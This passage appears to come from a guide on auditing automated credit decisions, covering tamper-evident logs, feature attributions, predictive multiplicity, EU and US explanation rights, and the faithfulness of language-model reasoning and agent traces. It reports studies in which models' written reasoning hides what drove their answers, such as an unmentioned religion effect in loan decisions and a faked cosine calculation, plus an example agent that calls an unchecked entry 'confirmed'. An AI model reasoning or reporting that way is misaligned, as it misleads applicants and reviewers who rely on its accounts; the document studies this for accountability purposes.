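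A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. However, it can't show that the model wrote the text, because a vendor could write the answer itself, run the correct model over it and submit the genuine internal values.

DiFR is probably the most practical choice for a lender that uses an openly published model through a vendor, because the lender can test a sample of answers at modest cost. An applicant without a copy of the model would need a cryptographic proof or attested hardware.

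### Missing and false entries

All of these methods protect or verify existing records. They don't show that the operator recorded everything, or that its entries were true when it made them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. The paper also proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't establish completeness if the audited party supplies all the entries. An action that the party never logged changes neither the entries nor the checkpoint, so both still verify. By this argument, *Mandato*'s checkpoints can only show that no entry has disappeared since the checkpoint was deposited, although *Mandato* states that they let an auditor verify completeness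 without trusting the operator.

Solozobov notes that, with the secure log Schneier and Kelsey designed in 1999, an intruder can't change entries made before the break-in without the change being detectable, but can still delete the log or add false entries afterwards.

Software failures can also leave gaps. To reduce them, the lender can hold back each refusal until it receives confirmation that the log has permanently stored the record. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) measures the overhead of these confirmations. Confirmations don't help if someone sends a refusal by a route that bypasses the log.

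To find deliberate omissions, a reviewer needs evidence that the lender doesn't control. This can come from the credit agency's invoices or from applicants. If the agency charged for 5,230 credit files and the lender logged 5,200 decisions, the lender should account for the other 30 files, some of which may be for withdrawn applications.

#### Example – checking receipts

The lender gives every applicant a signed receipt with a decision number as soon as the application arrives. An auditor later collects 300 receipts at random and asks the lender to prove that each decision is in the Merkle tree. If 1% of the records are missing, the probability that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record. If only 0.1% are missing, that chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 receipts to reach 95% again.

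The calculation assumes that people whose records are missing are as likely as anyone else to have a receipt and hand it over. A lender that planned to hide a decision might never issue a receipt. The lender must also deposit the root before it learns which receipts the auditor has, or it could restore those records first. A signed receipt with no matching record is strong evidence of an omission, but a small number of records could still be missing even if 300 receipts match.

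False entries are harder to catch. The missed payment that led to the refusal would pass every check in this section, because it was already in the file when the lender used it. If the agency signed each credit file, the lender could not invent a missed payment, but the agency's own mistake would carry a valid signature. Only comparing the file with outside facts, such as the applicant's real address, would reveal the mistake.

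### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Exceptions include cases where the law requires an organisation to keep the data or where it needs them for a legal claim. When no exception applies, the organisation must erase the data, which it cannot do if they are in a log that nobody can alter. Solozobov gives the example of decision records on a blockchain (a ledger copied across many computers), where developers have to keep the personal data elsewhere.

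The usual approach is to put only a commitment in the permanent log. The lender stores the applicant's data and a random number in an ordinary database, and adds the hash of the two, which is the commitment, to the Merkle tree. To erase the record, it deletes the data and the random number. The hash stays in the tree, so the proofs for other applicants still work. Alternatively, the lender can encrypt each record with a separate key and erase the record by destroying that key.

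Both methods require the lender to find every copy, including backups. The first method needs the random number because without it, someone could try every plausible combination of debt ratio and number of missed payments until the hash matched. Whether the remaining hash is still personal data may depend on who could link it to the applicant, for example through a decision number stored beside it.

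The lender could also use erasure as a cover for removing inconvenient records. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a cryptographic proposal for auditing secret records under secret rules, includes "accountable deletion" among its goals. In a simple version, the lender would add an entry with the decision number, the date, the legal ground and the person who authorised the erasure. A reviewer could then distinguish an authorised erasure from a missing record, but could no longer replay the decision. Before erasing a disputed refusal at the applicant's request, the lender should therefore explain that the applicant may lose the evidence needed to challenge it.

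## Explaining a single score or refusal

An applicant who is refused a loan usually wants to know why, and what would have led to an approval. Verified logs and matching replays don't answer either question in a form most people can use. Two kinds of explanation are widely used for models with a fixed list of inputs, which are common in credit, insurance and benefits. Shapley attribution divides a score among the inputs, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

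### Dividing a score among its inputs

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. When researchers apply the method to a model, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant. The calculation starts with the reference applicant, switches one feature at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how far each switch moves the score. It repeats this for every possible order of switching and takes the average. For feature i,

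φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The order makes no difference for the lender's z, because each feature adds to it separately. A feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that feature. The table compares the refused applicant (a debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 and one missed payment) with two invented reference applicants.

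| Reference applicant | Reference z | Contribution of the ratio | Contribution of the missed payment | Applicant's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: ratio 0.30, no missed payments | −1.950 | 1.5 × (0.40 − 0.30) = +0.150 | +0.350 | −1.450 |
| Just approved: ratio 0.55, no missed payments | −1.575 | 1.5 × (0.40 − 0.55) = −0.225 | +0.350 | −1.450 |

The same ratio of 0.40 counts against the applicant in the first row and in their favour in the second. Both calculations are correct, so a Shapley attribution means little unless the lender also states the reference.

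The order does matter for the probability of default, because the formula that converts z to a probability is curved. If we start from the typical applicant and switch the ratio first, the ratio adds 1.73 percentage points and the missed payment then adds 4.82. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 4.34 points and the ratio adds 2.20. The Shapley value is each factor's average over the two orders, which is 1.97 points for the ratio and 4.58 for the missed payment.

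Two features give only four combinations to calculate. German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants that researchers often use for tests, has 27 features in the version used in *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), which gives about 134 million combinations. Lenders therefore use software called SHAP. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes its two main shortcuts: KernelSHAP, which works with any model, and TreeSHAP, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

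### Finding a change that would have led to approval

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions without disclosing the model. The refused applicant has two simple ones:

- With no missed payments, the forecast would have been 0.142 and the lender would have approved the loan.
- With a ratio of 0.355, the forecast would have been just under 0.180 and the lender would also have approved it.

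To find the required ratio, the lender works backwards from its cutoff probability of 0.18. This corresponds to z = ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.516, so the ratio can be at most (−1.516 + 2.4 − 0.35) / 1.5, or about 0.356. An applicant who earns €2,000 a month would have to cut their monthly debt payments from €800 to about €710.

A model with many inputs has many possible counterfactuals, and the software has to choose among them. *Aumann-SHAP* used three search methods to generate three counterfactuals for one applicant in German Credit, and each raised the applicant's score from 0.144 to at least 0.8. Many programs look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how they compare, say, one missed payment with a few hundredths of a debt ratio. The smallest change may also be useless to the applicant if it requires being older rather than, say, paying off a debt.

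### Faithful explanations of a mistaken decision

These attributions and counterfactuals all describe the lender's model correctly, but none of them shows that the missed payment belonged to someone else. A reviewer discovered that only by tracing the entry to its source. If the lender gives only the counterfactual about the ratio, the applicant might spend months paying down debt to offset a payment they never missed. If it names the missed payment and the credit agency that reported it, the applicant has a good chance of spotting the mistake. The lender should therefore list the values it used and their sources, even when a counterfactual looks more helpful.

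A faithful explanation can also expose a fault in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German Credit and searched for the nearest single-feature counterfactual for every rejected applicant. In the closest one, the model would have accepted the applicant if they had asked to borrow 38 *more*. That is hard to justify as lending policy, and it gives the applicant a reason to challenge the model itself. This is the most extreme example from the search, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

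### Disagreement between methods

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, another popular method, in 2016. LIME generates variations on the applicant's data, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the results.

Suppose the lender applies LIME to z with the features in their original units. LIME returns about 1.5 for the ratio and 0.35 for the missed payment, so the ratio looks more important. Shapley attribution against the typical applicant reverses the ranking, with 0.15 for the ratio and 0.35 for the missed payment. LIME estimates how steeply the score rises with each feature, while Shapley attribution measures how far this applicant's value for each feature moved the score from the typical applicant's. A lender that reports only "the most important factor" could therefore truthfully name either feature.

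*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. The methods shared eight of their ten top features but ordered them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, which is too weak to rule out chance with only eight features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings were for the whole dataset, so they don't show how often the two methods would give the same applicant different reasons.

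More closely related methods agree more often. *Aumann-SHAP* changes how Shapley attribution divides the effects of features that act together. On German Credit, it gave the same order of priority as an equal split in 87.7% of cases.

Running LIME twice on the same applicant can also give different numbers, because its variations are random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. The study also tested the effect of grouping an input such as age into bins. In most settings, binning changed LIME's result for age less than rerunning LIME did. The paper warns that random variation may be hiding a real effect of binning, which could make LIME look stable.

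Agreement between methods is somewhat reassuring. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that when TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME show the same pattern, it is less likely to be a quirk of one technique, although the relationship the model learned may still be wrong. For the applicant who, according to the counterfactual, should have asked for more money, LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, but this agreement did not make the relationship more sensible.

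A lender could exploit these differences by trying several methods and references and sending the applicant whichever explanation is hardest to dispute. To prevent this, the lender should choose the method, the reference and any random seed before making decisions, and store them with the model version.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Even a perfect explanation of a model leaves open why the lender used that model. Suppose the lender's analysts fit a second equation to a slightly different sample of old loans:

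z = −2.5 + 2.1 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.10 × (missed payments)

Suppose also that it is right as often as version 3.1 across all past loans. The two can still disagree about individuals.

| Applicant | Version 3.1 | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.40, one missed payment | 0.190, refused | 0.174, approved |
| Ratio 0.50, no missed payments | 0.161, approved | 0.190, refused |

Statisticians have known for decades that models with near-identical accuracy can give conflicting forecasts for the same person. They call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and they call the conflict between forecasts predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Emily Black and colleagues that called the result a "crisis of justifiability". A loan applicant can reasonably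 ask why the lender chose a model that refuses them when a similarly accurate one would not.

Two models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced one model's predictions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

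The error rate limits how often two models can conflict. If two yes-or-no models are each wrong about 20% of people, they conflict about at most 40%, and only if they never make the same mistake. Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) derives a lower limit on agreement for any finite set of models and then measures agreement among models that forecast reoffending. The models agreed substantially more often than the limit guaranteed, and having many equally accurate models did not necessarily produce severe conflict. The result comes from one dataset of inmates, so a lender would have to test its own models.

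One way to run such a test is to train many comparable models and count how many give each applicant a different result from the model in use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes reporting this share as an "individual conflict ratio" and links it to the Act's accuracy provisions. If 30 of 100 comparable models would have approved an applicant the lender's model refused, the ratio is 0.30, and the lender might send the case to a loan officer.

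Alternatively, the lender can settle conflicts with a fixed rule. Singh and Castillo found that giving each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the models was an effective remedy for arbitrariness. *Aumann-SHAP* does the reverse in its German Credit test, giving each applicant the least favourable of three models' scores. Both rules are consistent, but they differ in who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Under the lenient rule, the lender in the example would approve both applicants in the table and probably have more defaults, while under the strict rule it would refuse both.

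### The case for models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A separate explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong about some people. Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. A large Rashomon set (the collection of equally accurate models) supports this, since it is likely to include a simple model.

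Singh and Castillo's work is consistent with Rudin's position. They built readable models that improved predictive performance and reduced differences in error rates between groups. They also made sure that progress in rehabilitation lowered an inmate's score. A lender could similarly require that asking for a larger loan never improves an applicant's chances.

One reply to Rudin is that her argument about unfaithful explanations applies best to methods such as LIME, which build a simpler imitation of the model. An exact Shapley attribution or a checked counterfactual is a narrower claim that can be entirely true, although it shows much less than the whole model would. Another reply is that a model open to inspection, such as a linear equation with 200 features, can still be too long for most people to follow. And when a complex model is more accurate, insisting on a simple one means refusing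 more people who would have repaid.

A readable equation also can't reveal an error in its inputs, such as a missed payment that was someone else's. Still, a readable model is the better default for a lender with a few well-understood inputs. The lender should have to show that a complex model performs well enough to justify the loss of readability.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

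Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under the SCHUFA ruling, these rights can also apply to a credit agency if a lender draws strongly on its score.

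The leading case on what the information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The information she later received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that Article 15 gives a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. The explanation has to:

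- describe the procedure and principles that the company actually applied
- let the person understand which of their data it used
- be concise and easy to understand.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (a counterfactual explanation). It treated checking the accuracy of the data as a separate part of the right of access. The refused applicant should therefore ask for both the explanation and a copy of the data, since the copy would expose a mistaken entry.

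A company can't withhold all information by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The EU Court of Justice also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

These rights had not changed by early December 2026, but changes were under discussion. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission's proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft by the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the position would let companies treat a request for access as excessive if they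 can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

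Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. Data protection law may therefore apply instead to the hypothetical lender, which decides without human involvement. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer makes the decision with help from a score.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that people can demand an explanation under Article 86 before the Act requires anyone to keep the records that would support it. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duty to build logging into high-risk systems does not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, 16 months later. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also starts in December 2027, so some may not know there is anything to ask about.

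Mahale also notes that the logging duty may not close the gap when it takes effect. Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision but not how the system produced its output, and the Act sets no minimum content for credit-scoring logs. The organisation that owes the explanation may also lack the technical details. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a model's developer leaves out information, the companies that build on the model, and then the employers that use it, can lack what they need.

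Despite its start date, Article 86 may not yet be enforceable against lenders. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also postponed the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its system does not yet count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are in service before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, which includes credit scoring, and that the legislators did not change the article's start date. Until a court decides, an applicant refused by a fully automated decision has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

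### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

US law is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

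The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. Choosing between these averages resembles choosing the reference in a Shapley attribution. If the lender compares the refused applicant with those it only just approved, whose average debt ratio might be 0.55, the missed payment is the only reason. If it uses all applicants, whose average is perhaps 0.30, the debt ratio is also a reason.

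A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a refusal relies on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute any errors. This notice may be more useful to the applicant than the list of reasons, because it tells them where to find and correct a mistake, such as someone else's missed payment in their file.

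## Tracing how a language model reached an answer

Shapley attributions and counterfactuals need a fixed list of inputs, such as the two in the lender's equation. Suppose the lender replaces the equation with a language model that reads the application form, the bank statements, the credit file and a letter from the applicant, writes out some reasoning, and ends with "approve" or "refuse".

If an analyst treats every token as a feature, a 2,000-token file has 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of tokens to keep or leave out, and most of the resulting texts would be gibberish. Using whole sentences as features reduces the number of combinations, but the result then depends on how the analyst divides the text. Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because an applicant could reword the letter in countless ways and would learn little from hearing that a different adjective would have led to approval.

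The model's written reasoning further complicates tracing because it is both an output and a possible cause of the decision. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Because the reasoning is already in plain language, people may too readily accept it as the explanation.

### What makes written reasoning faithful

Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. It is faithful if it reports what actually determined the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide this into four requirements, which would apply to a loan refusal as follows:

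- Causal relevance: the stated steps matter. If the reasoning cites a missed payment, replacing that statement with its opposite should affect the decision.
- Causal dependence: the refusal results from the stated steps, and the model did not add them to justify a refusal that had another cause.
- Completeness: the text mentions every factor that was critical to the decision.
- Soundness: the steps follow the relevant standards, such as logic and lending law.

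They apply soundness less strictly, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately. A faithful text also needs to describe only the internal calculations that are causally important.

A careful reader can catch some failures in a model's written reasoning. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct length of 13 without comment. When the reasoning omits a factor that influenced the answer, the text contains no such contradiction, so researchers test for omissions by planting a factor themselves.

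### The planted-hint test

The standard test has three steps:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

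Adding a hint to a question can make a model switch its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

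Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, and the type of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of hints saying that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

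These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Chua and Evans (2025) obtained another figure for DeepSeek-R1 in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, bringing the total to at least four.

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | 74.8% |
| Young, with a keyword search and then a panel of three models | 94.8% |

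Young's two figures come from the same set of runs. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while the judge decides whether the answer depended on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) found that the choice of method can also reverse rankings, with one Qwen model coming first by one method and seventh by the other. A lender therefore shouldn't choose a model by comparing rates from different studies. All the tests found omissions, however, and Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time.

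In a rougher keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A lender that stores only the final answer would therefore lose most of this evidence.

### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, which are artificial because a real loan file doesn't include the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard test questions, and Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found it in simulated lending.

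In one study, seven models acted as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Software proposed attributes that might influence a decision, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one of those attributes, and compared the models' decisions. It flagged an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

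In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 refused one version of an application and approved the other, though they differed only by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the refusal by calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, but explained the approval by saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in neither explanation. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

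A reviewer who saw only the refusal would find a plausible reason and a correct figure from the file. The problem shows up only when someone compares the two versions. Even then, the model answered each version once and its answers can vary between runs, so one changed decision doesn't prove that religion caused the change. The evidence of an effect comes from the whole set of applications.

### Whether incomplete reasoning is still useful

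Researchers disagree about what it means when a text omits the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any readable text has to leave out most of a model's calculation. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Allowing more computation per question raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings.

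They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the model's written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For instance, the sentence about religion might lead the model to write that the debt ratio is too high, and that statement might then lead to the refusal. The stated reason would be a real cause of the refusal, but the reader wouldn't learn what led the model to state it.

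Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable level of it dangerous when people rely on the text. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7% depended on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. They would keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring but require separate tests before anyone presents it as an explanation.

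The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning matters less to a refused applicant than to researchers. If religion affected the decision and the explanation leaves it out, the applicant has been misled either way. Zaman and Srivastava's results are still a good reason to keep the explanation, because it can help a reviewer find causes worth testing. The lender should label it in the decision record as model-generated text and not enter it as the reason for the refusal.

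### Features, replacement models and attribution graphs

A developer can also examine the model's internal calculations. Every number is available, but there are billions of them and they have no labels. Neurons, the small units that make up much of the model, are also hard to interpret because a single one may respond to several unrelated things.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how Anthropic approached this problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller commercial models:

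1. The researchers train a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses *features* in place of neurons. A feature is inactive most of the time and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. This replacement model had 30 million features.
2. They label features by reading passages of text that activate them.
3. They run the replacement model on one prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and add error terms to cover any remaining difference between the two models.
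4. They draw an attribution graph, in which the nodes include the active features and the links show how strongly each one affects other features and the output.
5. They remove the weak nodes and links, then group related features by hand.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or activate a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of a link is the activation of the first feature multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. For example, if the Texas feature had an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards the answer "Austin", it would contribute 1.2 to that answer.

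In the paper's introductory example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. The graph also contains a direct link between Dallas and Austin, as would be expected if the model had memorised the association.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The prompt names neither state, so these results are good evidence that the model worked out the state as an intermediate step.

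The same method can expose unfaithful reasoning. In another test, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but its written reasoning claimed to have done so and gotten 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match.

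### How often the method works and how much labour it takes

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. Because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them, the graph for the cosine problem couldn't show why the model used the suggested answer at all. A loan applicant may need that kind of information, such as why the model focused on one late bill among hundreds of transactions.

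Each graph also explains only one token of output. A refusal with 500 tokens of reasoning would need 500 graphs for full coverage, although an analyst would probably choose a few important tokens. For each graph, someone has to interpret the features, group them and test the result. The LessWrong forum post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck and presents software that does much of the grouping. It reports results for only two prompts, both about capital cities and much simpler than a loan file.

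Work published in 2026 may make the parts of a model easier to interpret. The company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, have one main function. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but some of the excitement excessive. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models with undisclosed designs. If they do, analysts might not need a replacement model, but they would still have to work out which of the many active neurons led to a particular refusal.

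Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the change at Google DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety problems it can help with soon, including investigations into why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Faithfulness rates measured on models from 2025 may therefore be too high for newer ones.

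### Whether two analysts would reach the same finding

A finding about a model's internals is weak evidence if another competent analyst using the same tools would report something different. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens with GPT-2 small, an early and relatively small language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. Software then searched the model's 32,491 internal connections for a circuit, a subset that is supposed to account for the behaviour.

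An analyst must make several choices before running such a search. Mahale varied seven of them, including how to disable a connection, score the result and set the size of the circuit, and took every setting from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file with a regulator, for example that a small number of components in the model's late layers produce the behaviour. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a claim.

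Mahale compared every pair of these claims and found that 73.2% of the pairs differed. For comparison, if ten analysts split four, three and three between three claims, 33 of the 45 pairs of analysts disagree, or 73%. The most common claim was that early layers were responsible for the behaviour, and the second most common was that late layers were, so the claims differed in more than wording.

Agreeing on some choices beforehand reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it.

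| What the analysts hold constant | Pairs of claims that differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The metric for scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the claim | 27.1% |

The circuits still contained some information. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs of claims differed, versus 42% for random circuits.

It is unclear how far these results apply elsewhere. They cover one small model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. They also don't cover attribution graphs, which use a different method and which Anthropic's researchers check by intervening in the original model. Someone would need to run a similar comparison on attribution graphs to find out how stable they are.

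### Explaining one refusal

Neither a model's written reasoning nor an analysis of its internals is reliable enough to explain why a lender refused a particular applicant. EU data protection law requires an account of the procedure and principles that the lender actually applied, but written reasoning may omit a decisive factor. Attribution graphs fail on most prompts, and a lender can't produce them without the model's weights. They are better suited to helping a developer investigate a serious incident.

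Rerunning the model many times gives more direct evidence. For the disputed refusal, a reviewer could run the file 100 times with the missed payment and 100 times without it, with random sampling switched on. If the model refuses the application 90 times with the missed payment and 20 times without it, the missed payment affects the decision, whether or not it appears in the reasoning. The reviewer should also change details that are absent from the reasoning, such as the applicant's name or religion.

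Small effects take many more runs to detect. If the model approves an application about half the time, a reviewer would need roughly 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 3.7 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Reruns also test only the changes the reviewer thinks of.

The lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the equation to make the decision and the language model only to extract the monthly debt payments. The lender should also have the model cite the lines of the bank statement that show those payments. A loan officer can then check the figure against the statement without knowing how the model found it, and the applicant can dispute individual lines.

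## Finding the responsible step in a chain of agent actions

The lender could also give the whole application to agents, which are language models that take a series of actions to complete a task. Agents search databases, read notes from past sessions, call other software and pass work to each other, so a decision may depend on something that happened many steps earlier. Suppose two agents handle application 48213 as follows.

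| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call: the intake agent plans its work | Get the credit file, then read the bank statements |
| 2 | Tool call: it requests the credit file | One missed payment |
| 3 | Memory read: it finds a note from an earlier case | "This agency's entries don't need an address check" |
| 4 | Model call: it reads the bank statements | A debt-to-income ratio of 0.40 |
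| 5 | Handover: it sends a summary to the decision agent | "One missed payment, confirmed" |
| 6 | Tool call: the decision agent asks for a score | 0.190 |
| 7 | Tool call: it sends the refusal | The applicant receives a letter |

The agent refused the loan at step 7, but the earlier steps had already determined that outcome. Another person's missed payment entered the process at step 2, a note at step 3 led the agent to skip a check, and at step 5 the agent added the word "confirmed" although nobody had confirmed anything. To prevent the next mistaken refusal, a reviewer has to work out which of these steps to fix.

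### Evidence and influence

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing an agent run as an execution-provenance graph, which builds on the PROV format. Some nodes are evidence units, such as the credit file or the memory note, whose content a reviewer can compare with other content. The rest are execution units, which are events with an actor and a time, such as a tool call. Nine kinds of link connect the nodes.

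| Links | Example from the refusal | How a reviewer establishes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Support, contradict, invalidate | The credit file supports the claim that the applicant missed a payment | Compare the contents |
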